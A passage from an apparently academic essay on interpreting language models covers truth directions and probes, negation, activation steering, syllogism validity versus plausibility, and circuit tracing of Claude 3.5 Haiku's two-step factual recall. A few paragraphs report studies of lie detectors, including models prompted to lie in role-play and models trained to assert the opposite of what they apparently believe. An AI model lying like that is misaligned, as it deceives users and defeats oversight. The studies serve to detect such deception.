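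Random games are a poor test of success relevance, because the best prediction of the text gives every legal move the same probability, so a model scores the same whether it follows the text or the rules. The model trained without C5 openings is a somewhat better test, since past continuations of that opening could not have guided it. Vafa and colleagues' results suggest a limit on how much correspondence with the board matters, because differences between boards with the same legal moves don't help predict the next move.

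*Representation in large language models* rejects the link between representation and success. Somebody who consistently reads a map of Toronto upside down will get lost but is still using the map. On this view, a state represents the board if it carries information about the board and plays a causal role in reliable behaviour related to it. The Othello edits support that claim for individual squares. They also support part of Williams's stricter claim, because predictions that fit the altered board are often wrong for the real one. Jin and Rinard's model still needs the corresponding experiment, which would alter the robot's state in the activations and test whether the next command changes to suit it.

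## Truth of a statement in a language model

A model that answers "false" to "The city of Chicago is in Canada" has to rely on what its weights retain from training, because the sentence doesn't determine where Chicago is the way a list of Othello moves determines the whole board. Many researchers explain such answers by a truth direction, a direction in the activations along which true statements have higher values than false ones.

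### Finding a truth direction

As with any probe, researchers start from the activations for statements with known labels. They usually record these at the end of the statement, because activations at earlier tokens don't depend on later ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction. If two true statements have activations (3, 1) and (2, 2) and two false ones have (1, 1) and (0, 2), the averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and the direction is (2, 0). The second component is 0 because the second unit has the same average in both groups.

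Most earlier studies used logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark argue that this direction can differ from the one the network uses. If another feature's direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression shifts its own direction to cancel the overlap. The new direction separates the statements better but no longer matches the truth direction.

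In "The Geometry of Truth", Marks and Tegmark studied three LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their statements followed simple templates about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". To decide which activations to study, they gave a model a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The answer shifted when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement or at the last token of the prompt. They chose the end of the statement, which comes after all the information about the city but before the model has to answer.

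In the two larger models, directions found from "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated true Spanish translations from false ones with over 95% accuracy, although the comparisons and the translations have almost nothing in common except being true or false.

### The word "not"

Probes from earlier in 2023 had failed a simpler test, classifying negated statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained theirs almost entirely on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for another LLaMA model and tested them on scientific facts, a topic absent from the training data. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on the affirmative facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training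 data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions, *g* and *s*. They approximate a statement's activations as

*a* = *μ* + *τg* + *τps*,

where *μ* is the average for the topic, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction *g* tracks truth. The product *τp* is 1 exactly when the statement without its "not" would be true, so *s* tracks whether Paris is in France, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it.

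The difference between true and false statements is 2(*g* + *s*) if they are affirmative and 2(*g* − *s*) if they are negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds *g* + *s*. On negated statements, the gap between its average readings for true and false ones is proportional to

(*g* + *s*) · (*g* − *s*) = |*g*|² − |*s*|².

If the two directions are equally long, the probe can't tell true negated statements from false ones. If *s* is longer, the probe ranks the false ones above the true ones, which would explain results worse than guessing.

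Bürger and colleagues found both directions in several families of models. Their probe, trained on affirmative and negated statements together, was about 94% accurate on new topics. It was equally accurate on 104 clear lies and truthful replies that a Llama 3 model produced in role-play, for instance as an estate agent selling a house with termites. Logistic regression was as accurate on the new topics but only 79% accurate on the role-play.

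Bürger and colleagues' account describes one layer, layer 12. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions in every layer of a Llama 3.1 model. In layer 7, *s* explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and *g* about 10%. In layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers *g* explained more than *s*. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones in almost exactly the reverse order in layers 4 to 10, but not in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a stage in the computation. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 might report a truth direction that mostly tracks whether the city and the country belong together.

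### Changing the answer

To test whether the models use the direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. The statements were Spanish translations, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and the model had to label each as TRUE or FALSE. Let *D* be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. For false statements, the size of the effect is

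(*D* after the change − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements).

If *D* is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the change raises it to 0.42 for the false ones, the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it normally calls true statements true. The table gives the effects of directions found by subtracting averages.

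| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, logistic regression on statements about cities and their negations gave effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although its probes sorted the translations about as accurately. So a direction can meet Harding's information condition even if another direction affects the answer more.

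The last row of the table casts doubt on the claim that these edits changed whether the model registered a statement as true. The direction in that row came from nonfactual text ending in either a likely or an unlikely word, but it had large effects in three of the four columns. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translations are nearly always more probable as text than false ones (the correlation between truth and probability is 0.95). For negated translations the correlation is −0.89, so repeating the edits on those would help to separate truth from probability. Checking the program condition also requires knowing how many individual answers changed, which can't be worked out from an average effect.

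### Harder statements and newer models

Poulis and colleagues tested Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on statements that take more steps to check. They scored each probe by how often it gives a random true statement a higher reading than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0 is perfectly reversed. In the later layers of the Llama 3.1 model, a direction found from simple statements about cities worked well for negations and for two statements joined by "and". The same direction mostly failed for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

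Training on harder examples didn't solve this. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. So the activations carry some information about the truth of the longer statements, but mostly along another direction. Similarly, in arithmetic, probes trained on single sums did much worse on equations with two operations, and probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. With three operations, the model may not have worked out whether the equation was right, in which case there was no truth value for a probe to find. Comparing the probes with the model's answers could have settled this, but Poulis and colleagues didn't do so.

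The direction also changed when the prompt began with a question about whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, it was almost at right angles to the direction found without a question. But the activations for prompts with a question came from the end of the prompt, after the word "Answer", where the model was about to reply, so the new direction may partly track the coming reply. Either way, the direction found while a model reads a statement may not be the one that controls its answer to a question about that statement.

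*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) rejects a universal truth direction. It compares probes trained on different tasks in Qwen 2.5, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 models. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were aligned. I think this conclusion is too strong. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so even 0.4 would indicate that two directions have something in common. The probes were also trained with logistic regression, which can produce a direction tilted away from a shared one to cancel features specific to each task. And Poulis and colleagues group this paper with studies of whether a model's own answers are correct, which is a different question from whether the model registers a given statement as true.

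The failures of transfer are harder to dismiss than the angles, and they fit other recent results that Poulis and colleagues describe. Bao and colleagues found in 2025 that truth directions transferred well to logical variations of a statement but less well to broad question sets, and Haller and colleagues found that probes were fragile when they changed the wording. For the present-tense form of structural explanation, a shared mechanism is therefore plausible for short statements of fact but doubtful for statements that require counting or several steps of arithmetic.

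### Proxies for truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the datasets make proxies for truth hard to avoid. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose labels nobody disputes, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the remaining statements, the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most people. A probe that tracked any of these properties would pass the same tests as one that tracked truth.

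Nor can researchers escape the problem by doing without labels. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Collin Burns and colleagues, trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. The probe's two readings, *p*₊ and *p*₋, should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to zero, so training minimises

(1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

A probe can satisfy this by detecting the word "not". In Levinstein and Herrmann's test on the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%.

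They also argue more generally that consistency can't single out truth, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. This sum is correct, but the method compares a statement with its negation. When a truth is obscure, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for that property would score both low and fail the consistency test. The argument therefore applies mainly to datasets that contain only well-known facts, as most do.

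Experiments have distinguished truth from some of the properties that correlate with it. To test whether truth probes only detect likely text, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. These probes did well on affirmative statements about translations but worse than chance on statements where the more probable ones tend to be false. For example, "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the sentence false. The truth directions therefore carry information beyond likelihood.

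Arithmetic gives some evidence about whether a probe tracks truth or only common assertion, because people rarely write down any particular sum. When Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on single sums in Llama 3.1, it averaged 0.96 on simple facts about cities, their negations and their conjunctions, without any question in the prompt. A direction that tracked only how often people assert a statement shouldn't transfer like this. However, the experiment doesn't test popular errors, which are false but often asserted. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the statements they used were too uncontroversial to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

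Another proxy for truth is what a given speaker would say. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses that people then checked. Many of the eight probes tested failed to track whether answers were true, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. This comparison is fairer because a probe could succeed just by recognising the character if all the false answers came from the conspiracy theorist and all the true ones from an ordinary assistant.

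In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to assert the opposite of what they apparently believed, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the models' beliefs. The detectors may have tracked something that usually accompanies a prompted lie, or the extra training may have changed how the models represent truth. In either case, success on prompted lies is poor evidence that a probe tracks what a model takes to be true.

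### A fact that changes after training

Even if a probe passed all these tests and its direction controlled the model's answers, it wouldn't follow that the model answers "false" because the statement is false.

Suppose Norway replaced the krone with the euro a month after a model's training ended. The statement "Norway's currency is the krone" would become false, but the model's activations would stay the same and it would still answer "true". It would also still answer "false" to "Norway's currency is the euro", even though that statement would have become true, so the statement's falsity can't be the reason the model answers "false" today.

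Strictly speaking, falsity doesn't program for the answer "false" if the model answers "true" to even one false statement. On Pettit's more lenient definition, it depends on how often the model answers "false" to false statements. Suppose a model answers 500 true and 500 false statements correctly when its training ends. Some years later, 50 of the true statements have become false and 10 of the false ones have become true. Although nothing in the computer has changed, the model now answers "false" to 490 of the 540 false statements, or 91% rather than 100%.

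Whether the model takes a statement to be false explains its answer better than whether the statement is false. The model took exactly 500 statements to be false when training ended, it takes the same 500 to be false now, and it still answers "false" to all of them. This explanation also covers statements that the model got wrong from the start. If a model learned a popular error from its training text, that error explains its answer.

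"It answered 'false' because the statement is false" is still a useful shorthand while few facts have changed since training. It is a lenient program explanation with a high success rate, and it lets people predict answers without looking inside the model. It is a poor explanation for statements about facts that have changed, and the person asking may not know which those are. Adding the new facts to the prompt can help, since this changes the input. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Schouten and colleagues showing that an added premise can shift a truth probe's output for the statement that follows.

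### What "taken as true" requires

Saying that a model answers "false" because it takes a statement to be false explains nothing if taking the statement to be false just means answering "false". Levinstein and Herrmann return to this problem in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets four standards for an internal state to count as something like a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

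Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. A mistake about the krone doesn't count against the state's accuracy, because no training text reported the change. Coherence requires consistent readings across negations, combinations and rewordings, so a model that takes "Norway's currency is the krone" as true should take its negation as false. Uniformity requires that researchers can read the state in the same way for every subject. A direction that pointed towards truth for cities and towards falsehood for animals would fail this requirement. Use requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output.

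Under these standards, whether a model takes a statement as true depends on much more than one answer. The standards also resemble the tests of the two accounts, since uniformity is close to Davies's common causal factor and edits to activations are meant to establish use. For short factual statements, the directions in later layers do well on accuracy and fairly well on coherence. Marks and Tegmark's edits give some support for use, but only for affirmative translations. Uniformity fails for counting and longer arithmetic, so "the model took the statement as false" is a reasonable explanation of its answer about Chicago but a speculative one for its answer about the five cities.

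The explanation must also include the circumstances. A model prompted to play a conspiracy theorist might take a statement as false and still answer "true". The statement's being taken as false could program for the answer "false" only when the prompt calls for a straight answer.

### Truth in the training text

The facts at the time the training text was written may help to explain why the model has a truth direction, even if current facts don't explain its current answer. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this puts no direct pressure on it to represent truth. Some sceptics infer that it can't, but Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that this confuses what training rewards with what the trained system does. Tracking truth might help a model predict text, much as it helped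 our ancestors survive.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way that tracking whether statements are true could help a language model predict text. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so knowing whether the last statement was true helps to predict the next. Suppose half of all statements are true and each has a 90% chance of having the same truth value as the one before it. Tracking whether the previous statement was true then reduces a model's uncertainty about whether the next one will be true from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. This would also explain why models internally mark statements as true or false when nobody has asked them to.

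Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on text of this kind. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction, which improved its predictions. They also report supporting evidence from pretrained language models. The transformer's training is close to Dretske's recruitment, except that it had to build the state first, as in the addition network.

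However, training can't favour truth over a property that coincides with it in the text. Where the two differ, as with popular errors, training favours the other property. If otherwise reliable encyclopaedias all repeat a mistake, a model predicts their text better by grouping the mistake with the true statements around it. The property that shaped the weights is then something like "what reliable texts assert". Later training on human ratings has the same weakness, because it rewards answers that the raters accept.

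Truth can still be a structuring cause indirectly. Reliable writers say that Paris is in France largely because it is. If Paris had always been in Italy, they would have written that, and the model would have learned it instead. The facts at the time of writing therefore affected the model's weights through the writers. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary system, SmartCredit, with a similar history. Its programmers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given to past customers, so creditworthiness affected its weights only to the extent that the assessors had judged it correctly.

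The way a truth direction developed during training can explain why a low value along it leads to "false", but not why a particular sentence, such as "Norway's currency is the euro", has a low value. To explain that, researchers have to examine how the trained model processes the sentence. Similarly, when SmartCredit gives a bank customer named Lucie a score of 550, the bank can't explain why she in particular got that score just by telling her how SmartCredit was trained.

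## Validity of an argument in a language model

Norway could change its currency after a model's training ended, but no later event could make a valid argument invalid. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, even if nobody would believe them. Take this syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats.

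If we assume that canines exist, the argument is valid, because any canine would be both a dog and a cat. But the conclusion is false. The next argument has a true conclusion and is invalid:

No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore, some dogs are canines.

If we replace "canines" with "fish", the premises are still true but the conclusion becomes false, so the premises never guaranteed it.

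People judge an argument's validity partly by whether its conclusion is believable, so they tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Psychologists call this a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that humans and models both judged syllogisms more accurately when the content supported the logically correct answer.

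### Two overlapping directions

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families. Their 1,280 syllogisms covered all 64 combinations of premises, half with plausible conclusions and half with implausible ones. The models had to answer "valid" or "invalid", either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table gives the share of correct answers for two of the models.

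| Argument | Qwen2.5-7B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible | 28.7% | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, plausible | 80.8% | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| Invalid, implausible | 93.1% | 98.0% | 100% |

The content effect is measured as the average of two differences in accuracy. The first is how much more accurate a model is on plausible valid arguments than on implausible ones, and the second is how much more accurate it is on implausible invalid arguments than on plausible ones. For the larger model's immediate answers, these differences are 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, so the content effect is 0.35. Across the ten models, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 for immediate answers and never exceeded 0.15 when the models reasoned step by step.

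Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for a validity direction and a plausibility direction in the activations at the last token before the answer. Like Marks and Tegmark, they found each direction by subtracting the average activation of one group of examples from that of another, but they grouped the examples by the model's own answers. For plausibility, they gave the model only the conclusions and had it call each one true or false. In the two models they describe most fully, the cosine similarity of the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. As a control, they compared the validity direction with directions for whether a request was harmless and whether one term was more general than another, and found similarities between −0.17 and 0.13.

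Adding the plausibility direction in certain late layers usually changed a model's answer from "invalid" to "valid", and subtracting it usually changed "valid" to "invalid". Steering along the validity direction likewise reversed judgements of whether a statement was true. In nine of the ten models, such steering reversed more than 75% of answers in at least one layer, and in the tenth it reversed at most about 50%.

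### Where the overlap might come from

One possible explanation is that both directions partly track approval, since the model is about to answer "valid" or "true", and both are favourable answers. The low similarity with the direction for "harmless" is evidence against this, but not conclusive, because "valid" is closer in meaning to "true" than to "harmless". Reversing the question, for example by asking "Is this false?", would help test this explanation.

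The method could also produce some overlap, because it sorts arguments by the model's answers, and those answers depend on plausibility. The accuracies in the table imply that 67% of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B immediately called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. If the model had two equally strong features at right angles, this imbalance alone would give the measured directions a similarity of about 0.29, well below the reported values. Step-by-step reasoning also removes most of the imbalance, yet Bertolazzi and colleagues found no significant change in similarity.

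Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the similarity of the directions was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect. But when models reasoned step by step, the content effect nearly disappeared although the directions stayed just as similar, so overlap alone doesn't produce the effect. Perhaps the written reasoning determines the answer and the late layers only repeat it.

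### Steering against the content effect

To reduce the bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activations during the validity task, subtracted those during the plausibility task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, while average accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still made about as many mistakes, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was plausible.

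They describe this as disentangling validity from plausibility. However, they add the same vector for every argument, which doesn't change the differences between arguments in that layer. The validity and plausibility directions are differences between averages, so in that layer these directions stay as close to each other as before. The improvement must come from how later layers respond to the shifted activations.

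Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, built a steering vector from the difference between activations that led to correct answers and activations that led to biased mistakes. In the smallest Llama 3.2 model, steering raised accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6% and reduced the content effect from 44.0 to 6.4 percentage points. Without example answers in the prompt, steering gave no improvement in two of the eight models. In two others, including that Llama model, the best results came from steering towards the activations that had led to mistakes. Steering one way improved accuracy on valid arguments and steering the other way improved it on invalid ones, which helps explain this result. The vector seems to partly control how readily the model answers "valid".

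Valentino and colleagues therefore also tried choosing the steering direction separately for each argument. They compared the model's activations on the argument with stored activations from arguments whose validity they knew, and steered according to whether most of the nearest ones came from valid or invalid arguments. This improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points in models that had not responded to a fixed vector. The activations evidently contain information about validity that those models don't fully use, so they meet Harding's information condition better than her use condition.

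*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also varies the intervention by argument. It pairs ordinary syllogisms with abstract versions and trains small modules to move the ordinary ones' activations towards a space defined by the abstract ones. Unlike a fixed vector, such a module can change the differences between the activations for different arguments.

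### A circuit for completing syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 345 million parameters, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B. Some attention heads copy B from the first premise, which favours the wrong completion. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice, and a later head uses this to lower B's probability. Further heads carry C to the end of the prompt.

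When the terms were letters, removing these heads damaged performance, and keeping only these heads fully preserved it. When the terms were ordinary words, these heads were still necessary, but they were sufficient only if the premises were true, unlike those in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Kim and colleagues also changed the subject of the argument, here "pilots", which is irrelevant to the choice between "people" and "blond". On average, this reduced the model's preference for the right completion when the terms were words, but not when they were letters. They attribute the difference to other heads that bring in knowledge about the world.

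Calling this a validity circuit would be a mistake. "All A are B" also follows from the premises, since it repeats the first one, so the task tests whether the model prefers a new conclusion to one already stated in the premises. A repeated middle term is also only a proxy for validity. For example, "All A are B. All C are B" repeats B, but "all A are C" doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on 15 valid forms of syllogism, and the model reached 60% accuracy on only four of them. Invalid forms with a repeated term would better test whether the circuit responds to validity or to repetition.

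### Negation and word-level entailment

Geiger, Richardson and Potts examined a simpler logical relation earlier, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the entailment. They collected 2,678 pairs of sentences that differed in one such word, with and without "not". They proposed that BERT computes a variable, *lexrel*, which records which of the two words entails the other, and then reverses this value if the sentences contain "not".

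They used interchange interventions to test the hypothesis at one location in the network, running about seven million swaps. Within each of four separate subsets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, every swap between two examples had the predicted effect. Together the subsets contain 245 examples, or 9% of the total. The 9% is a share of examples, not the success rate of all the swaps, and the search could have missed larger subsets.

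If swaps affected the answers at random, even one subset with more than 20 examples would be extremely unlikely. But chance is a weak baseline, because similar words may behave alike for reasons unrelated to entailment. The largest subset involved only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset. A 2021 follow-up by Geiger and colleagues, on sentences with words such as "every" and "some", showed why the swaps were needed. The relation between two noun phrases could be decoded with probes from nearly every location examined, but swaps showed that it affected the answer at few of them.

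Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, returned to the sentences with "not" and used distributed alignment search, which looks for a suitable rotation of the activations. All the swaps for word-level entailment now had the predicted effect, although this was measured on the data used to fit the rotation. However, they could divide the coordinates that seemed to represent entailment into one part for each word, and swapping a single word's part still had the predicted effect about 98% of the time. Apparently, that layer stored "flowers" and "plants" separately, and later layers computed which entails which. In their same-different network, by contrast, they could not divide the state for "the left pair matches" into the identities of the two items.

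A state can pass an interchange test for a logical relation while representing only the related items, not the relation itself. "BERT answered 'entails' because flowers are plants" may still be a good program explanation, since nearly all word pairs with that relation may lead to the same answer. But it would be wrong to add that this particular state represented the relation.

### Whether validity still explains the answer

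Steering along the validity direction doesn't isolate validity if it also changes judgements of plausibility. But even when the two directions overlap, the value along one can be changed without changing the value along the other. Suppose the plausibility direction is *p* = (1, 0) and the validity direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Adding *v* to an activation raises its value along *p* by 0.6. Subtracting 0.6*p* from *v* gives (0, 0.8). Adding this vector instead raises the value along *v* by 0.64 and leaves the value along *p* unchanged.

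Bertolazzi and colleagues steered only along the whole directions, so their results don't show what steering along this remainder would do. If it changed the model's answers from "invalid" to "valid" without changing its judgements of truth, the model would have a feature specific to validity. If it had no effect, the model might have a single feature for something like acceptability, which is high for both sound reasoning and believable conclusions.

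Program explanation requires researchers to choose the realisers without looking at the output, though it doesn't require them to change validity alone. Bertolazzi and colleagues defined the validity direction by the model's own answers, so a fair test has to choose the patterns by whether the arguments are actually valid.

On that test, the explanation "It answered 'valid' because the argument is valid" is less precise because plausibility also affects the answer. When conclusions were implausible, Qwen2.5-32B, answering immediately, called 61% of valid arguments and 2% of invalid ones valid. When conclusions were plausible, it called 100% of valid arguments and 32.5% of invalid ones valid. Validity therefore raises the rate in both groups, but it makes the answer "valid" much less certain when the conclusion is implausible. Qwen2.5-7B called only 29% of valid arguments with implausible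 conclusions valid, so the explanation fails for those arguments even on Pettit's lenient definition.

Program explanation can accommodate the overlap by replacing validity with a property that fits the patterns better. If the model has only a feature for acceptability, then the fact that it registers an argument as acceptable may program for the answer "valid". Citing validity would then be too specific to meet Yablo's requirement of proportionality, and would wrongly predict that the model ignores believability.

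### Arguments in the training text

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models conflate validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises, and so true conclusions. They didn't test this explanation, but the arithmetic of recruitment shows how it could work.

Suppose a model learns to predict whether a writer will accept an argument. Out of 100 arguments, writers accept 80 that are valid and plausible and 3 that are valid and implausible. They reject 2 that are invalid and plausible and 15 that are invalid and implausible. If the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for acceptance, the average gradient is −0.415 for the weight from a validity feature and −0.39 for the weight from a plausibility feature. Both weights therefore grow at nearly the same rate. The model can learn to rely on validity alone only from the five arguments that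 have one property but not the other. Plausibility may also be easier to compute, because it requires checking one statement instead of relating three.

The program explanation describes the drop in accuracy on implausible arguments. A structural explanation would add that the model makes mistakes there because its training seldom included those combinations of validity and plausibility. But the same training history would count against saying that the model is wired as it is because a feature tracked validity, since tracking plausibility was rewarded almost as much.

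In the study of negation, Geiger and colleagues changed BERT's training data. After training on a standard dataset, BERT correctly classified 94.4% of the word substitutions without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it. It had evidently learned to answer by the relation between the words, and only 38 examples in the dataset had negation in both sentences. Adding a dataset with about 18,000 such examples made almost no difference. The researchers then trained BERT on examples in which "not" reversed the entailment, and its accuracy on negated sentences with new words rose to 90%. BERT therefore needed examples in which the relation between the words differed from the relation between the sentences, not just more examples of negation.

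Valid arguments with false conclusions and invalid arguments with true ones help separate validity from plausibility. Arguments with made-up words also help, because they are neither plausible nor implausible. In an earlier study, Bertolazzi and colleagues trained models further on arguments with made-up words. This improved the models' accuracy but, according to Valentino and colleagues, didn't fully remove the content effect, the tendency to judge an argument's validity by its plausibility. Even removing the effect completely would show only that new training can separate the two properties. To test whether the original training text caused models to conflate them, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models from the start on texts in which validity and plausibility coincide to different degrees.

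## An intermediate step in a two-part factual question

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it may just have learned that "Austin" tends to follow such prompts. Truth and validity are properties of what the prompt states, but Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A model could therefore answer correctly without representing Texas at all, so checking whether it does requires examining its internal activity.

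Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that Haiku uses both routes at once.

### Sparse features

A single unit in Haiku often responds to many unrelated things because of superposition. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's units using features that are easier to label. The transcoder does not imitate the model's attention heads.

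Each feature reads the activations *x* at one layer along its own direction. Its value *a* is *w·x* if this exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. The features of that layer and all earlier layers then add up to an imitation *ŷ* of the original units' output *y*. Training minimises

Σ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + *λ* Σ tanh(*c*‖*dᵢ*‖*aᵢ*),

where *dᵢ* contains the weights by which feature *i* affects the output, and *λ* and *c* are constants that the researchers choose. The first sum penalises bad imitation. The second penalises active features, and because the function tanh levels off at 1, it depends mostly on how many features are active and less on how strongly. The result is sparse, meaning that few features are active at a time. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token.

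To label a feature, researchers read passages of text that activate it. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the answer. The strength of a link is the value of the feature it starts from, multiplied by a weight. They then discard the weaker links and group similar features by hand. The features in the "Texas" group vary, and one of them responds to text about law and government in Texas.

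### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together they promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also link directly to "Austin" features, bypassing Texas.

The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself. They set groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Doing this to the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the ones for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they did it to the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

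Because the attention patterns were held fixed, the method nearly guaranteed that suppressing a feature would affect the features directly linked to it, as predicted. Effects further along, especially on the answer, are better evidence.

The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of "California" features. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swaps with other places also produced the matching capitals, though places that weren't American states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

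### What the method leaves unexplained

The imitation of Haiku's units still has a normalised error of 21.7%. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference exactly, but nobody can interpret them.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the units in a smaller, 18-layer model with features and added no corrections, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy cases didn't inflate the figure. For one example prompt, they could trace 61% of the influence on the model's answer back to the prompt through features alone. Discarding the weaker parts of a graph typically removes 90% of its features and about 20% of the behaviour it accounts for.

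The graphs also take attention patterns as given. When Haiku was asked which of three years World War II ended in, it chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that information about "B" had reached the end of the prompt, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as successes. The Dallas study can therefore show that a "Texas" step exists in Haiku, but not how often the model answers such questions this way.

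### Unspoken steps in later models

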